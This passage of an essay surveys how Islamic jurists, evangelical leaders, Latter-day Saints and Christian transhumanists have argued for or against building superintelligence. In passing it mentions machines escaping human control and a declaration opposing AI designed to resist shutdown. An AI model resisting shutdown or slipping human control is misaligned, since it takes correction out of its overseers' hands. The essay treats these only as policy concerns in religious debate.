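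Jurists can't estimate the chance of catastrophe themselves. Mohammed Ghaly, a scholar of Islamic bioethics in Qatar, has called the biomedical scientists who advise Islamic councils "co-muftis", because their account of the facts shapes the ruling. Computer scientists would have the same role here, but they disagree about the risk. IslamiCity's *Fatwa in the Age of AI*, drawing on the approach of official fatwa institutions, says that technology will always be a tool and "cannot override human will". If that were true, the risk of catastrophe would count for much less in a ruling. But this is a claim about engineering, and some computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, think machines could escape human control.

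Opponents can argue that even a safe superintelligence would conflict with Islamic law's purpose of protecting the intellect. Jurists use this purpose to explain the ban on wine, and a machine that did everyone's thinking might leave their minds just as idle. AbuTaleb and colleagues suggest that AI should support human moral reasoning rather than replace it. But unlike a drunk person, someone with a superintelligence can still choose to reason. Some early Muslims objected to writing down the Prophet's sayings, partly because people who relied on books might stop memorising them. Later Muslims wrote the sayings down anyway, and jurists built much of their law on the collections.

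### Pork and Friday trading

Jurists distinguish what is forbidden in itself, such as eating pork, from what is forbidden because of something else. Quran 62:9 tells believers to stop trading when they hear the call to Friday prayer, and the next verse tells them to go out and seek God's bounty once the prayer is over. Trade is not wrong in itself, but at that hour it keeps people from the mosque. A ban on superintelligence based on the danger of catastrophe would be a conditional prohibition of this kind.

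Jurists also accept different excuses for acts forbidden in themselves and acts forbidden because they can lead to something worse. Eating pork is forbidden in itself, and only necessity, such as starvation, permits it. For the second kind of act, many jurists accept an ordinary need, so a doctor may examine parts of a patient's body that he could not otherwise look at. If building superintelligence were forbidden in itself, the hope of better medicine would not be enough to permit it. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that their method of weighing benefits and harms does not apply to an act that is clearly forbidden.

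Even a prohibition in this category is not necessarily permanent. Wine that turns into vinegar by itself becomes lawful because it no longer intoxicates. Jurists say more generally that a ruling lasts as long as its reason does. A permanent ban on superintelligence therefore needs a reason that no improvement in the machine could remove. Four arguments from Islamic theology might supply one.

### God's deputy on earth

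In Quran 2:30, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, a deputy or successor, on earth. They object that this creature will shed blood. God teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels don't know, and orders the angels to bow to Adam. An opponent of superintelligence can argue that God gave the office of *khalifa* to human beings, and that nobody may transfer it to a machine.

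*Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, a 2025 essay by the Moroccan-American professor emeritus Assahifa, makes the angriest version of this argument. He believes that the leaders of AI research want to replace humanity with an immortal species of machines, which he compares to Satan, who refused to bow to Adam. He calls the project "a grave form of disbelief", but he is not a jurist and does not claim to issue a fatwa, and he invites Muslim scholars to give their opinions. If he is right about the goal, no safety test would excuse it, but his charge would not apply to engineers who want to cure malaria. He also traces nuclear power, space exploration and the internet to the same Christian dream of restoring Adam's lost perfection, and suspects that all the Western science Muslims have adopted may conflict with their faith. Few Muslim jurists would accept such a broad condemnation.

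*Answering Divine Love*, a paper on superintelligence and human distinctiveness, interprets premodern Sunni commentators as holding that knowledge and stewardship set humans apart from the angels, and argues that superintelligence would take away both distinctions. It proposes that humans are instead distinguished by their capacity to respond to God's love, an idea drawn from the thirteenth-century mystic Ibn al-Arabi. Like the Orthodox idea of people as priests of creation, this removes one reason for a ban.

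Commentators also disagree about the word *khalifa*. Some take it to mean God's deputy, while others think it means that Adam succeeded earlier inhabitants of the earth, in which case the verse does not give humanity a unique role. Opponents of superintelligence may find more support in Quran 33:72, where the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse a trust that God offers, and humanity accepts it. Amaliah, a Muslim women's magazine, describes recent work that draws on the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abdurrahman to argue that this trust gives people responsibilities towards God, knowledge and creation. A trustee may hire an assistant but remains responsible for what happens. Like the Christian argument from human responsibility, this argument counts against letting a machine govern but not against consulting one.

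### Altering and imitating God's creation

In Quran 4:119, Satan vows to make people slit the ears of cattle and alter God's creation. Jurists have cited the verse against castration and some other changes to the body, along with a saying of the Prophet against tattooing and filing gaps between the teeth for beauty. But they allow circumcision and surgery. In one report, a man named Arfaja lost his nose in battle and wore a silver one until it began to smell. The Prophet told him to get a gold one, though Muslim men may not normally wear gold.

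The commentator al-Tabari (d. 923) preferred to read "God's creation" in this verse as God's religion, which people corrupt when they disobey him. Even on a literal reading, the verse is about changing creatures that already exist. An engineer who trains a model changes silicon and electricity, which people have done for decades without objection from jurists. The verse is a better argument against some kinds of genetic engineering or brain implants than against superintelligence.

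The Prophet also said that on the Day of Resurrection God will punish image-makers and tell them to give life to what they made. Weltch, in *Is It Permissible to Produce Robots That Don't Resemble Human Beings?*, applies this saying to robots, following a fatwa from Dar al-Mustafa, a seminary in Yemen. He calls it a major sin to make a robot with all its limbs, even one for cleaning, but he lets people keep such a robot for housework. He exempts children's toys, because the Prophet let his wife Aisha play with dolls. Some jurists of the Shafi'i school allow a figure with no lower half, since a living creature could not survive like that, but others forbid even this. Weltch also mentions scholars who think an image is strictly forbidden only if people worship it.

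This ruling depends on outward shape, so a missing liver makes no difference. The rule would not cover a superintelligence without a body, and neither would the biblical rules on carved images. An opponent of building one can reply that the shape matters less than the reason for the rule. In another saying, God asks who does greater wrong than a person who tries to create as God does, and challenges such people to make a single grain.

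*Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), an article on classical Islamic theology, argues that present AI does not meet the theological conditions for creation, knowledge or agency, because it lacks reason, soul, spirit and intention. If so, the engineers have not created anything in the sense reserved for God. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a sculptor has not created life either, and God's command to bring his work to life exposes his failure. A better defence is that the Quran allows people to create in a lesser sense. It calls God "the best of creators" (23:14), and it describes Jesus shaping a bird from clay, which came alive by God's permission (5:110). On this view, the sin is trying to rival God, so the charge depends on the builders' aims, as the Christian charge of pride does.

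*Mimicking man, reaching God?* (Tengku Sembok, 2026) considers whether superintelligence is plausible in light of Islamic thought. A scholar who concluded that only God could make a superintelligence would have no reason to forbid people from making one, but might forbid them from claiming to have made one.

### The calf that lowed

Associating partners with God, called *shirk*, is the gravest sin in Islam. In *The Future and the Artificial*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhary (2024) finds a warning in the Quran's account of the golden calf. While Moses is on the mountain, a man called al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their valuables and make a calf. The calf seems to low, and they take the sound as a reason to worship it. Chaudhary compares the melted gold to the books and art that companies feed into language models, and the lowing to the fluent speech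 of machines that understand nothing.

He wants individuals and communities to remain free to refuse AI without suffering any disadvantage, but he does not ask for a ban. Like the Amish, such communities could hardly keep that freedom once outsiders had built a superintelligence. A reader who took his condition seriously could therefore support a prohibition until governments had found a way to protect people who refuse.

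The Quran's idea of worship includes more than bowing. Verse 9:31 accuses some people of taking their rabbis and monks as lords. According to a well-known report, a convert named Adi ibn Hatim protested that they had not worshipped these men, and the Prophet answered that they had let them permit what God forbade and forbid what God permitted. Jurists could object that merely making a clever machine is not *shirk*, but on this account a nation that let a superintelligence decide what was right and wrong would be guilty of it, even if the machine were safe and nobody prayed to it.

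The best Islamic basis for a permanent rule concerns what authority a machine may have. AbuTaleb and colleagues, for example, forbid AI to issue fatwas on its own. They worry about errors, but they also argue that a scholar must intend his ruling, be able to explain how he reached it, and answer for it to God and the community. Even a machine that never made a mistake would not meet that requirement. They allow scholars to use AI for research, so a superintelligence that only searched old manuscripts would not break the rule.

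### What Muslim authorities have ruled

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* is the closest thing to an international ruling. Jurists from the Academy, which belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, adopted it in Doha in May 2025. It declares the development and use of AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions.

- Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
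- It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult religions or their symbols.
- It must protect information, rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten individual, social or national security.
- Those who use it must be honest and transparent and keep proper records.

The jurists did not mention superintelligence, but their conditions cover development as well as use. A jurist who expected a catastrophe could therefore already call the project unlawful under the second and fifth conditions. He could not read the fifth literally, because it would then also prohibit cars, which all threaten somebody's security. The Academy also recommended studying whether AI could have legal personality and holding further meetings on its ethics.

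Before voting, the jurists reviewed the Riyadh Charter on AI, which the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) launched in September 2024 with ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO. According to ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, and Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reported that the vote was unanimous. ICESCO (2025) announced that its head also chaired the drafting committee for the Academy's session on AI, so the charter and the resolution are not independent. In ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), officials describe the aim in regulatory terms, as "proper utilization of AI applications" in education, science and culture.

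Egypt's muftis have been strictest about religious uses of AI. In January 2026, Dar Al-Ifta forbade Muslims to rely entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). Yet in *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, imagines a teenager asking whether the Prophet would use AI today, and replies that the Prophet taught Muslims to use the tools available to them for human well-being. Delegations from more than 80 countries attended a Cairo conference on training muftis for the age of AI, according to Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*.

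Scholars at Al-Azhar, Sunni Islam's most prestigious mosque and university, in Cairo, have written articles about AI in their own names, not as rulings by the institution. Muhammad's *Al-Takyeef Al-Fiqhi Lil-Robotat Al-Zakiyah Al-Khadmiyyah Wa Ishkalayat Istikhdamiha* treats service robots as beneficial. *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (2025) is by Abdelnour, a theologian with posts at Al-Azhar and in Oxford.

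Iran's Shia clergy have also been willing to use AI. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that leading clerics see a supporting role for AI in issuing fatwas, and that the seminary in Qom has entered a partnership involving it. In *Quranic Strategies and Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Ameli argues that AI can do harm only if people neglect ethics in developing it, though he writes as an academic. Some individual Muslims have signed interfaith appeals about AI, but no Islamic legal council or fatwa authority, Sunni or Shia, appears to have asked for a ban on building superintelligence, even a temporary one.

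A Shia authority has condemned another dangerous technology, however. In 2005 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a fatwa against producing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons. Outsiders have long disputed how binding the fatwa was. In 2024 Khamenei's adviser Kamal Kharazi said Iran would have to change its military doctrine if its existence were threatened, which is an argument from necessity. A government that had renounced superintelligence on religious grounds could make the same argument if it believed an enemy was about to build it.

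## Evangelical Protestant positions

Evangelical Protestant leaders have addressed AI in resolutions, open letters and guides for churches, none of which binds believers. Some leaders regard AI as a tool that people should govern well, while others want to stop work on superhuman AI until it is safe. The view that nobody should ever build superhuman AI is much harder to find in print.

### A tool under human rule

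The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on 11 April 2019. The first signers endorsed it only on their own behalf. Christianity Today (2019) counted about 65 of them, including the Convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. Strode (2019), in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, put the number at nearly 70.

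Their starting point is Genesis 1:28, where God tells the first human beings to fill the earth, subdue it and rule over the animals. Evangelicals often call this the creation mandate, and many take it as a command to develop what the world contains, by building farms, cities and machines. On this reading, engineers who build AI for good purposes are obeying God. Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019) welcomed the approach, complaining that religious statements on technology often sound "curmudgeonly and reactionary". (The phrase "dominion theology" can also mean something more political, the belief that Christians should govern society by biblical law. The American Calvinist R. J. Rushdoony taught a version of it in the 1970s, but a person can accept the creation mandate without it.)

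The mandate also limits what people may do with AI. The signers deny that any technology should take over the dominion "entrusted solely to humanity" or that people may cede their moral accountability to a machine. This limit is permanent, because no improvement would turn a machine into a human being. But like the Catholic and Islamic arguments from responsibility, it restricts only the authority people give a machine and doesn't limit how capable they make it. In their last article, the signers expect AI to far surpass many human abilities and tell Christians not to be afraid.

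WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019) excerpts a newspaper article in which an evangelical AI scientist was glad that religious leaders had taken up the subject but found the document disappointing. The scientist reminded readers that real AI was "mindless and usually disembodied", unlike the android in *Star Trek*.

Southern Baptist delegates, called messengers, adopted a resolution on AI in New Orleans in June 2023. According to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*, theirs was the first national denomination to pass a definitive statement on AI ethics. In the Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, the messengers reject both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection". They expect machines to surpass human ability "in particular ways", but say that human worth comes from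 bearing God's image, not from what people do. They call for regulation rather than a ban, asking civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care.

Richard Land, who led the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission from 1988 to 2013, wrote in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that the convention's resolutions are not binding but are a serious sign of what Southern Baptists agree on at the time.

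The messengers have since focused on other subjects. The 2025 resolutions that made news were on same-sex marriage, sports betting and pornography (Christianity Today, 2025). In Orlando in June 2026, the messengers adopted eleven resolutions, according to Religion News Service's *Southern Baptists oppose amnesty, political violence, women pastors at annual meeting* (2026). None of the eleven drafts in *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) is about AI. The closest affirms that a church must meet in person and that digital tools cannot replace the ministry of its pastors and members.

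RaShan Frost, the ERLC's director of research, is the best example of someone who sees AI as a tool in need of guidance. In his foreword to *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, he writes that AI "is here to stay" and that Christians need wisdom to engage with it. He and his team deny that AI is neutral, since people who use a tool every day come to value the efficiency it offers. They want Christians to ask whether they should use these tools, not only whether they can. That question might lead somebody to refuse superintelligence, but the ERLC team applies it to a pastor who lightly edits sermons that AI has drafted, an intern who has AI summarise his theology books, and teenagers who have never written a school paper without it.

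### Winning the race

On 21 May 2025, evangelical leaders sent President Trump an open letter, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). The ministers Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, led the effort. Fox News counted eighteen signers soon afterwards. Later signers included a retired Church of England vicar and Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

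The signers support American AI development with few reservations. They want the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and tell the president that "there is no alternative" to winning the AI race. They ask him to develop tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This objection would disappear if engineers learned to control such machines, although the signers also say that creating an intelligence greater than ours raises "profound theological and ethical questions". Their main practical request is for an advisory council that includes people of faith, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

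Politics helps explain why they asked for so little. Around eight in ten white evangelical voters supported Trump in 2024, and his administration has opposed most limits on AI. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* notes that Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore served on an evangelical board for his first campaign. Men with these ties can get a letter read in the White House, but they could lose that access by demanding a ban. They tell Trump that God has positioned him "for such a time as this". The phrase comes from the book of Esther, where Mordecai urges the queen to risk her life by asking the king to spare the Jews. The signers do not repeat Mordecai's warning that she will die if she keeps silent.

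Evangelical leaders have opposed the administration more openly over state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which brings together dozens of American denominations, joined other faith leaders in objecting. The NAE's *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* argues that because AI can serve good and evil purposes, both federal and state governments must protect people from harm. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the clause then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Faith leaders opposed it in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). Congress left the measure out, but in December Trump ordered federal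 lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

A conservative pastor can defend state AI laws without criticising AI development, by appealing to states' right to govern themselves and to child safety. He would find it much harder to defend a ban on superintelligence to a congregation that has heard the president say America must beat China.

People who want strict limits on AI are also courting evangelical leaders. The Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement on Superintelligence, posted the letter to Trump on its website. It also pays for teaching materials on AI safety, which two non-profits are trying out first in mosques and in evangelical churches in Southern California, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). When evangelical documents repeat the institute's conditions almost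 word for word, they are weak evidence of what evangelicals would have concluded from the Bible on their own, although the pastors' concern may still be sincere.

### The red line drawn in Rome

Five months after the letter to Trump, Moore signed two documents that went further, the Statement on Superintelligence and the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence. Christian and Jewish leaders signed the joint statement in Rome at a summit of about forty people organised by the American Security Foundation, an advocacy group. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the Rome signing to 22 October 2025, the day the Statement on Superintelligence came out, while Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* gives 23 October.

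The evangelical signers included NAE president Walter Kim, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, and Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, which promotes harmony between science and Christian faith. Jewish signers included Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem and Rabbi David Bashevkin. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025) names two Catholic scholars who also signed. Paolo Benanti helped open the summit, and Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, presented a plan to grade AI programs on how accurately they describe religion.

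The signers ask for AI that is accurate, transparent, private and secure, and that serves human dignity and the common good. They say that companies, governments and believers must all keep AI "under human control", and they worry that "authoritative" systems already subordinate human judgement. They also promise not to worship AI, "no matter its achievements".

The Rome signers define superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They write that humanity needs a "collective moral red line" and that nobody should build superintelligence until "we agree" that it is safe and controllable and that the public wants it. The Future of Life Institute launched a similar conditional prohibition the same day, but its signatories want a broad scientific consensus on safety. The Rome signers' test is vaguer because "we" could mean scientists, voters or everyone, and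 it might give clergy a say that the institute's document does not.

The next sentence in the Joint Statement is hard to reconcile with the condition. In it, the signers say that AI can truly serve humanity only by "remaining a tool", but they have just described superintelligence as AI that "moves beyond tools". If both descriptions are right, superintelligence could never truly serve humanity, which would be a reason never to build it. The word "until" suggests that the signers did not mean this. They probably borrowed both phrases from campaigners without comparing them closely.

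Some of the people who drew the red line gave it little attention. The National Association of Evangelicals' account of the summit lists the five principles and the protections for children but doesn't mention superintelligence. It also calls the Joint Statement the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", the name of a 2020 text that the statement cites. When participants met again in Athens in 2026, they reaffirmed the Joint Statement and started a project called Moral Compass to train religious leaders and measure AI systems against ethical and religious values, according to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*.

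Kim repeated the demand in March 2026 by endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence with the same two conditions as the Statement on Superintelligence. He is listed as an individual, and the NAE is not among the listed organisations, though Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders is. Kim and Moore are therefore the clearest evangelical supporters of a conditional ban, but Kim has not committed the NAE's member churches to one.

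International bodies have even less power to commit anyone to a position. The World Evangelical Alliance is a network of national alliances, each of which would have to persuade its own churches. The Lausanne Movement, which the evangelist Billy Graham helped start in 1974, issued its *Seoul Statement* at a 2024 congress in South Korea. In the last of the statement's seven sections, the movement asks Christians to discern and steward new technology, a position close to Frost's.

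### How many say "never"

None of these documents contains a call to renounce superintelligence permanently. Moore came closest when he called such machines immoral in his comment on the Statement on Superintelligence, but he was referring to machines that nobody can control. There is therefore little evidence that evangelicals who sign public statements hold the third view. These statements are a poor guide to what pastors preach, because the United States has tens of thousands of independent congregations, and a minister who told his congregation that superintelligence is an abomination would have no reason to announce it publicly.

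The Pro-Human signers, including Kim and Moore, hold that nobody should design AI that resists being shut down, improves itself autonomously, or would deserve to be a legal person. These prohibitions have no end date, but an engineer could in principle build a superintelligence without any of these features.

The 2026 Southern Baptist draft on assisted suicide opposes it unconditionally, "in all its forms," and predicts that legal safeguards will erode, as it says they have in Canada and the Netherlands. A Baptist could similarly argue that people who set conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence will end up weakening those conditions. But the draft's main objection to assisted suicide is that somebody intentionally kills an innocent person, which would still apply if every safeguard held. An opponent of superintelligence who relied only on the erosion of safeguards would have no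 such objection.

### Sinful judges

Many evangelicals, especially Calvinists, believe in total depravity, the doctrine that sin has damaged every part of a person, including the power to reason, though it has not made everyone as wicked as possible. Sin is a reason to distrust the people who would own a superintelligence, and total depravity is also a reason to doubt the judgment of those who would decide whether it was safe. Scientists who own shares in AI companies may convince themselves that it is safe, and a public that wants cures may be eager to believe them. An evangelical could conclude that no human consensus would ever be reliable enough to justify lifting a ban on superintelligence.

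John Calvin would probably not have gone that far. In his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* he praised pagan writers' achievements in law, medicine and mathematics, and regarded their abilities as gifts of God's Spirit. He thought fallen people reasoned far worse about God. Checking whether an off switch works is more like medicine than theology, so a Calvinist may trust engineers to do it, provided they have no stake in the answer.

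### What the Bible does not mention

The Bible, the final authority for evangelicals, does not mention computers. The 2023 messengers nonetheless affirmed that God's word is "more than sufficient" for any ethical question AI might raise. Since it contains no rule about superintelligence, they must mean that it contains the principles from which Christians can work out what to do.

A permanent ban on superintelligence is difficult to teach as a religious duty. The *Baptist Faith and Message*, the Southern Baptists' confession, says God has left the conscience free from human commandments that are contrary to his word "or not contained in it". A pastor who told his congregation that building superintelligence is always a sin would have to derive the rule from a biblical text, and other evangelicals could check his reasoning. The most promising text is the dominion mandate in Genesis, since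 a machine that nobody can control is not under human dominion, but this argument would not rule out a superintelligence that people could control.

Southern Baptists condemn some things the Bible doesn't mention. They oppose sports betting, for example, because of what the Bible teaches about greed and love of neighbour. They could oppose superintelligence on similar grounds if they thought companies were pursuing it out of greed and at the expense of workers, but that would be an objection to the companies' conduct and would no longer apply if the conduct improved.

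### The end of the world

Many American evangelicals expect a period of deception and persecution before Christ returns. In Revelation 13 an image speaks, and nobody may buy or sell without the mark of the beast. A believer who thought superintelligence would be that image would want nothing to do with it. Yet if prophecy foretells the machine, no law can prevent it. What remains is a personal refusal to build it or to bow to it, which is a lifelong commitment but not a policy. (The investor Peter Thiel fears instead that the Antichrist will win power by promising to restrain technology.)

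Belief in God's control of history can also make the danger seem smaller. The 2023 messengers quoted their confession that God will end the world "in His own time and in His own way", and added that no technology could usurp his power. Someone who believes this may infer that AI will not wipe out humanity, and so reject the main secular reason for a ban. But a catastrophe could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the world, and trust in God's promises has not stopped Christians from taking precautions. Dutch Calvinists built dykes even though God had promised Noah that no flood would ever again destroy the earth.

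## Theologies that favour building advanced AI

Some believers think people ought to build very advanced AI because God wants them to. Their simplest argument is about healing, and is similar to the Jewish appeal to the duty of saving life. Jesus cured the sick and told his disciples to do the same, and most Christians now regard surgery and vaccines as ways of obeying him. If a superintelligence could cure cancer, someone who forbade it would be like the rich man in Luke's gospel, who feasted every day while a sick beggar lay at his gate. The victims of a ban are easy to overlook, since nobody would know which patients the machine could have saved.

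This argument counts against never building superintelligence, because that would let those patients die even if engineers could build the machine safely. But a believer could accept the argument and still want the world to wait for proof of safety.

### Becoming like God

Latter-day Saints, or Mormons, have a further reason to welcome great increases in human power. In April 1844 their founder, Joseph Smith, told a conference of his followers that God had once been a man and that they had to learn to become gods themselves. He also taught that spirit is a finer kind of matter. On his account, human beings are God's children in a nearly literal sense and can grow up to be like him, whereas most Christians believe that God made everything from nothing and differs in kind from his creatures.

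Fourteen people founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. In its affirmation, members say that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" for exalting people, and they hope these means will help bring about immortality and the resurrection.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which most Mormons belong, does not sponsor the association and is more cautious. In March 2024 it published principles for its own use of AI, covering spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability. Its leaders promised to use AI to "support and not supplant" the connection between God and his children. That November the apostle David Bednar warned young adults that AI could bring them blessings but could also weaken their moral agency, their ability to choose and act for themselves. The Church teaches that people become like God through Christ's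 atonement and through ordinances such as baptism, which technology can't provide. It appears to have no official position on building superintelligence.

### The New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, argues that people who trust in humanity's technological future should also have faith in God. He and Joseph West first formulated their New God Argument in 2008. The version below slightly simplifies the wording of the current one, given in *New God Argument Version 4.0* (Cannon, 2026).

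1. Our civilisation probably won't die out before it becomes superhuman.
2. Either we will probably die out first, or we will probably centralise power once we are superhuman, or superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.
3. Once we are superhuman, we will probably decentralise power.
4. Therefore superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.
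5. Either we will probably die out first, or we will probably not create many worlds that copy our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilisation probably created our world.
6. Once we are superhuman, we will probably create many such worlds.
7. Therefore a superhuman civilisation probably created our world.
8. Therefore our world probably has a superhuman creator, and such creators are probably more compassionate than we are.

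Cannon claims that anyone who trusts in our superhuman potential should also trust in something that may qualify as God. He says this does not prove God exists. The second premise rests on the idea that a civilisation whose members all hold great power can survive only if they cooperate. The fifth premise adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about computer simulations. If advanced civilisations run many copies of their own past, the people in the copies far outnumber the people in the originals, so we are probably in a copy.

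Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, examined the 2022 version of the argument and found it valid only if "probably" means a chance above 50 per cent. He cited a survey in which some people used the word for chances as low as 45 per cent. Cannon could fix this by stating a figure. Wójtowicz also saw a contradiction, because the argument begins with superhumans descended from humans and ends with humans created by superhumans. This is less damaging than it looks, since the creators and the descendants can be different civilisations. But the creators would need an origin too, so the argument does not establish the existence of a God who made everything, as worshipped by Jews, Catholics and Muslims.

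Wójtowicz makes a stronger objection when he calls the case for compassion "hardly convincing". Cannon writes that decentralised power would require cooperation "practically indistinguishable from compassion". But the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war for four decades largely out of fear, and people who cooperate well with one another still keep hens in cages. A superhuman civilisation might keep peace among its own members and still be indifferent to the weaker beings in the worlds it made.

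The two halves of the argument are also in tension. A compassionate civilisation would hesitate to create a world with smallpox in it, so the more plausible the fourth step is, the less plausible the sixth becomes. Mormons can answer that life on earth is a school in which people must meet hardship in order to become like God. But this answer relies on Mormon doctrine, and the argument was supposed to persuade people who start from science and technology.

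The argument also does not make the future look safe. Suppose we have a 60 per cent chance of surviving to become superhuman, and would then have a 60 per cent chance of spreading power widely. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is only 36 per cent, so we would be more likely to end up extinct or under a single ruler.

Cannon's premises support only some ways of building superintelligence. In the 2022 version he defined superhumanity as humanity's own superintelligent descendants. He has in mind people who improve themselves, and a machine that replaced them would not fulfil his hopes. He also treats centralised power as a failure, so a Mormon transhumanist who accepted the whole argument would have good reason to oppose a company that wanted to be the sole owner of a superintelligence.

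### Created co-creators

Other Christians have similar hopes without believing that God was once a man. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association, founded in 2014, affirm that God's mission is to renew creation and that Christ calls people to join in that work by working against "illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". They see science and technology as a natural outgrowth of being made in God's image. Their affirmation does not mention AI.

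The American Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner gave this outlook its best-known phrase in *The Human Factor* (1993), where he called human beings God's "created co-creators". They are created because God and evolution gave them a nature they did not choose, and co-creators because they are free to shape what comes next. Rabbis similarly described people as partners in creation. Hefner thought people should use their freedom to bring about the future that is "most wholesome for the nature that has birthed us", which includes the human community and the rest of the living world.

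In Hefner's view, new technology cannot in itself intrude on God's role, because God gave people the job of making new things. But a superintelligence would fail his test if it made most people useless or poisoned rivers to cool its processors. The American theologian Stanley Hauerwas rejected this way of talking about human work altogether. In 1983 he attacked John Paul II's encyclical on labour in an essay subtitled "A Critique of a Remarkably Bad Idea", arguing that God had already finished creating the world and did not need people to complete it. Even if he was right, people may still build things without finishing God's work, just as they may cook dinner.

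Friedrich Dessauer, a German Catholic and a pioneer of X-ray treatment, made larger claims. In *Prometheus and Christ*, hommepresse summarises his view that God gave people technology to free them from animal need so that their souls could develop, and that technology is the greatest event in history since Christ's resurrection. It is not obvious, though, that farmers who no longer fear famine spend the extra time praying.

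The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) believed that evolution was drawing human minds together towards a final unity in Christ, which he called the Omega Point. In the 1940s he was already praising electronic computers for speeding up research. The Vatican warned Catholics in 1962 about serious errors in his books, though recent popes have cited him with approval. Christian transhumanists took from him the idea that technology is part of a spiritual history with a goal. But he expected love to unite people without erasing their individuality, which a machine that managed everybody efficiently would not have done.

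The Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), an Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's "common task" was to bring all its dead ancestors back to life by scientific means. He thought that children owe their lives to their parents and should give them life in return. If he was right, people have a duty to pursue almost any knowledge that might help, and permanently giving up superintelligence could mean abandoning the dead.

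Vladimir Solovyov, the most famous Russian philosopher of the time, praised Fedorov's plan as the first step forward on Christ's path since Christianity began. But he told Fedorov that resurrecting people who still wanted to devour one another would be pointless.

### Grace and going beyond

Leo XIV accepts part of the co-creators' case. In November 2025 he told a Vatican forum of Catholic technologists that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation" (quoted in the newsletter *Letters from Leo*), and he repeated the idea in paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He thinks this participation gives designers a moral responsibility.

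His criticism of transhumanism begins a few paragraphs later, in paragraphs 115 to 117. In paragraph 120 he writes that to give up the human adventure for the sake of "a supposed overcoming of every limit" would mean ceasing to be human. But he does not tell people to stop wanting more than they have. Cardinal Fernández (2026), head of the Vatican's doctrinal department, said when he presented the encyclical that everyone has a genuine desire "to go beyond" and that grace is what truly makes this possible. Grace is the help that God freely gives people, and above all a share in his own life. Leo develops the point in paragraphs 127 and 128, just after writing that humanity must never be surpassed.

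Catholics and transhumanists are closer than either group might expect on the idea that humans can become godlike. In the fourth century Athanasius, bishop of Alexandria, wrote that God became man so that we might become God, and the Catholic Catechism quotes him. The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) ends with a section headed "The gift of divinisation as true humanisation". By divinisation, Catholics mean that people share in God's life while remaining creatures.

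They disagree with the transhumanists about how it happens. In Catholic teaching, people most need friendship with God and a will that loves what is good, and nobody can manufacture a friendship. A drug that let a miser live for nine hundred years would not cure his greed. Solovyov made the same point to Fedorov about the resurrection.

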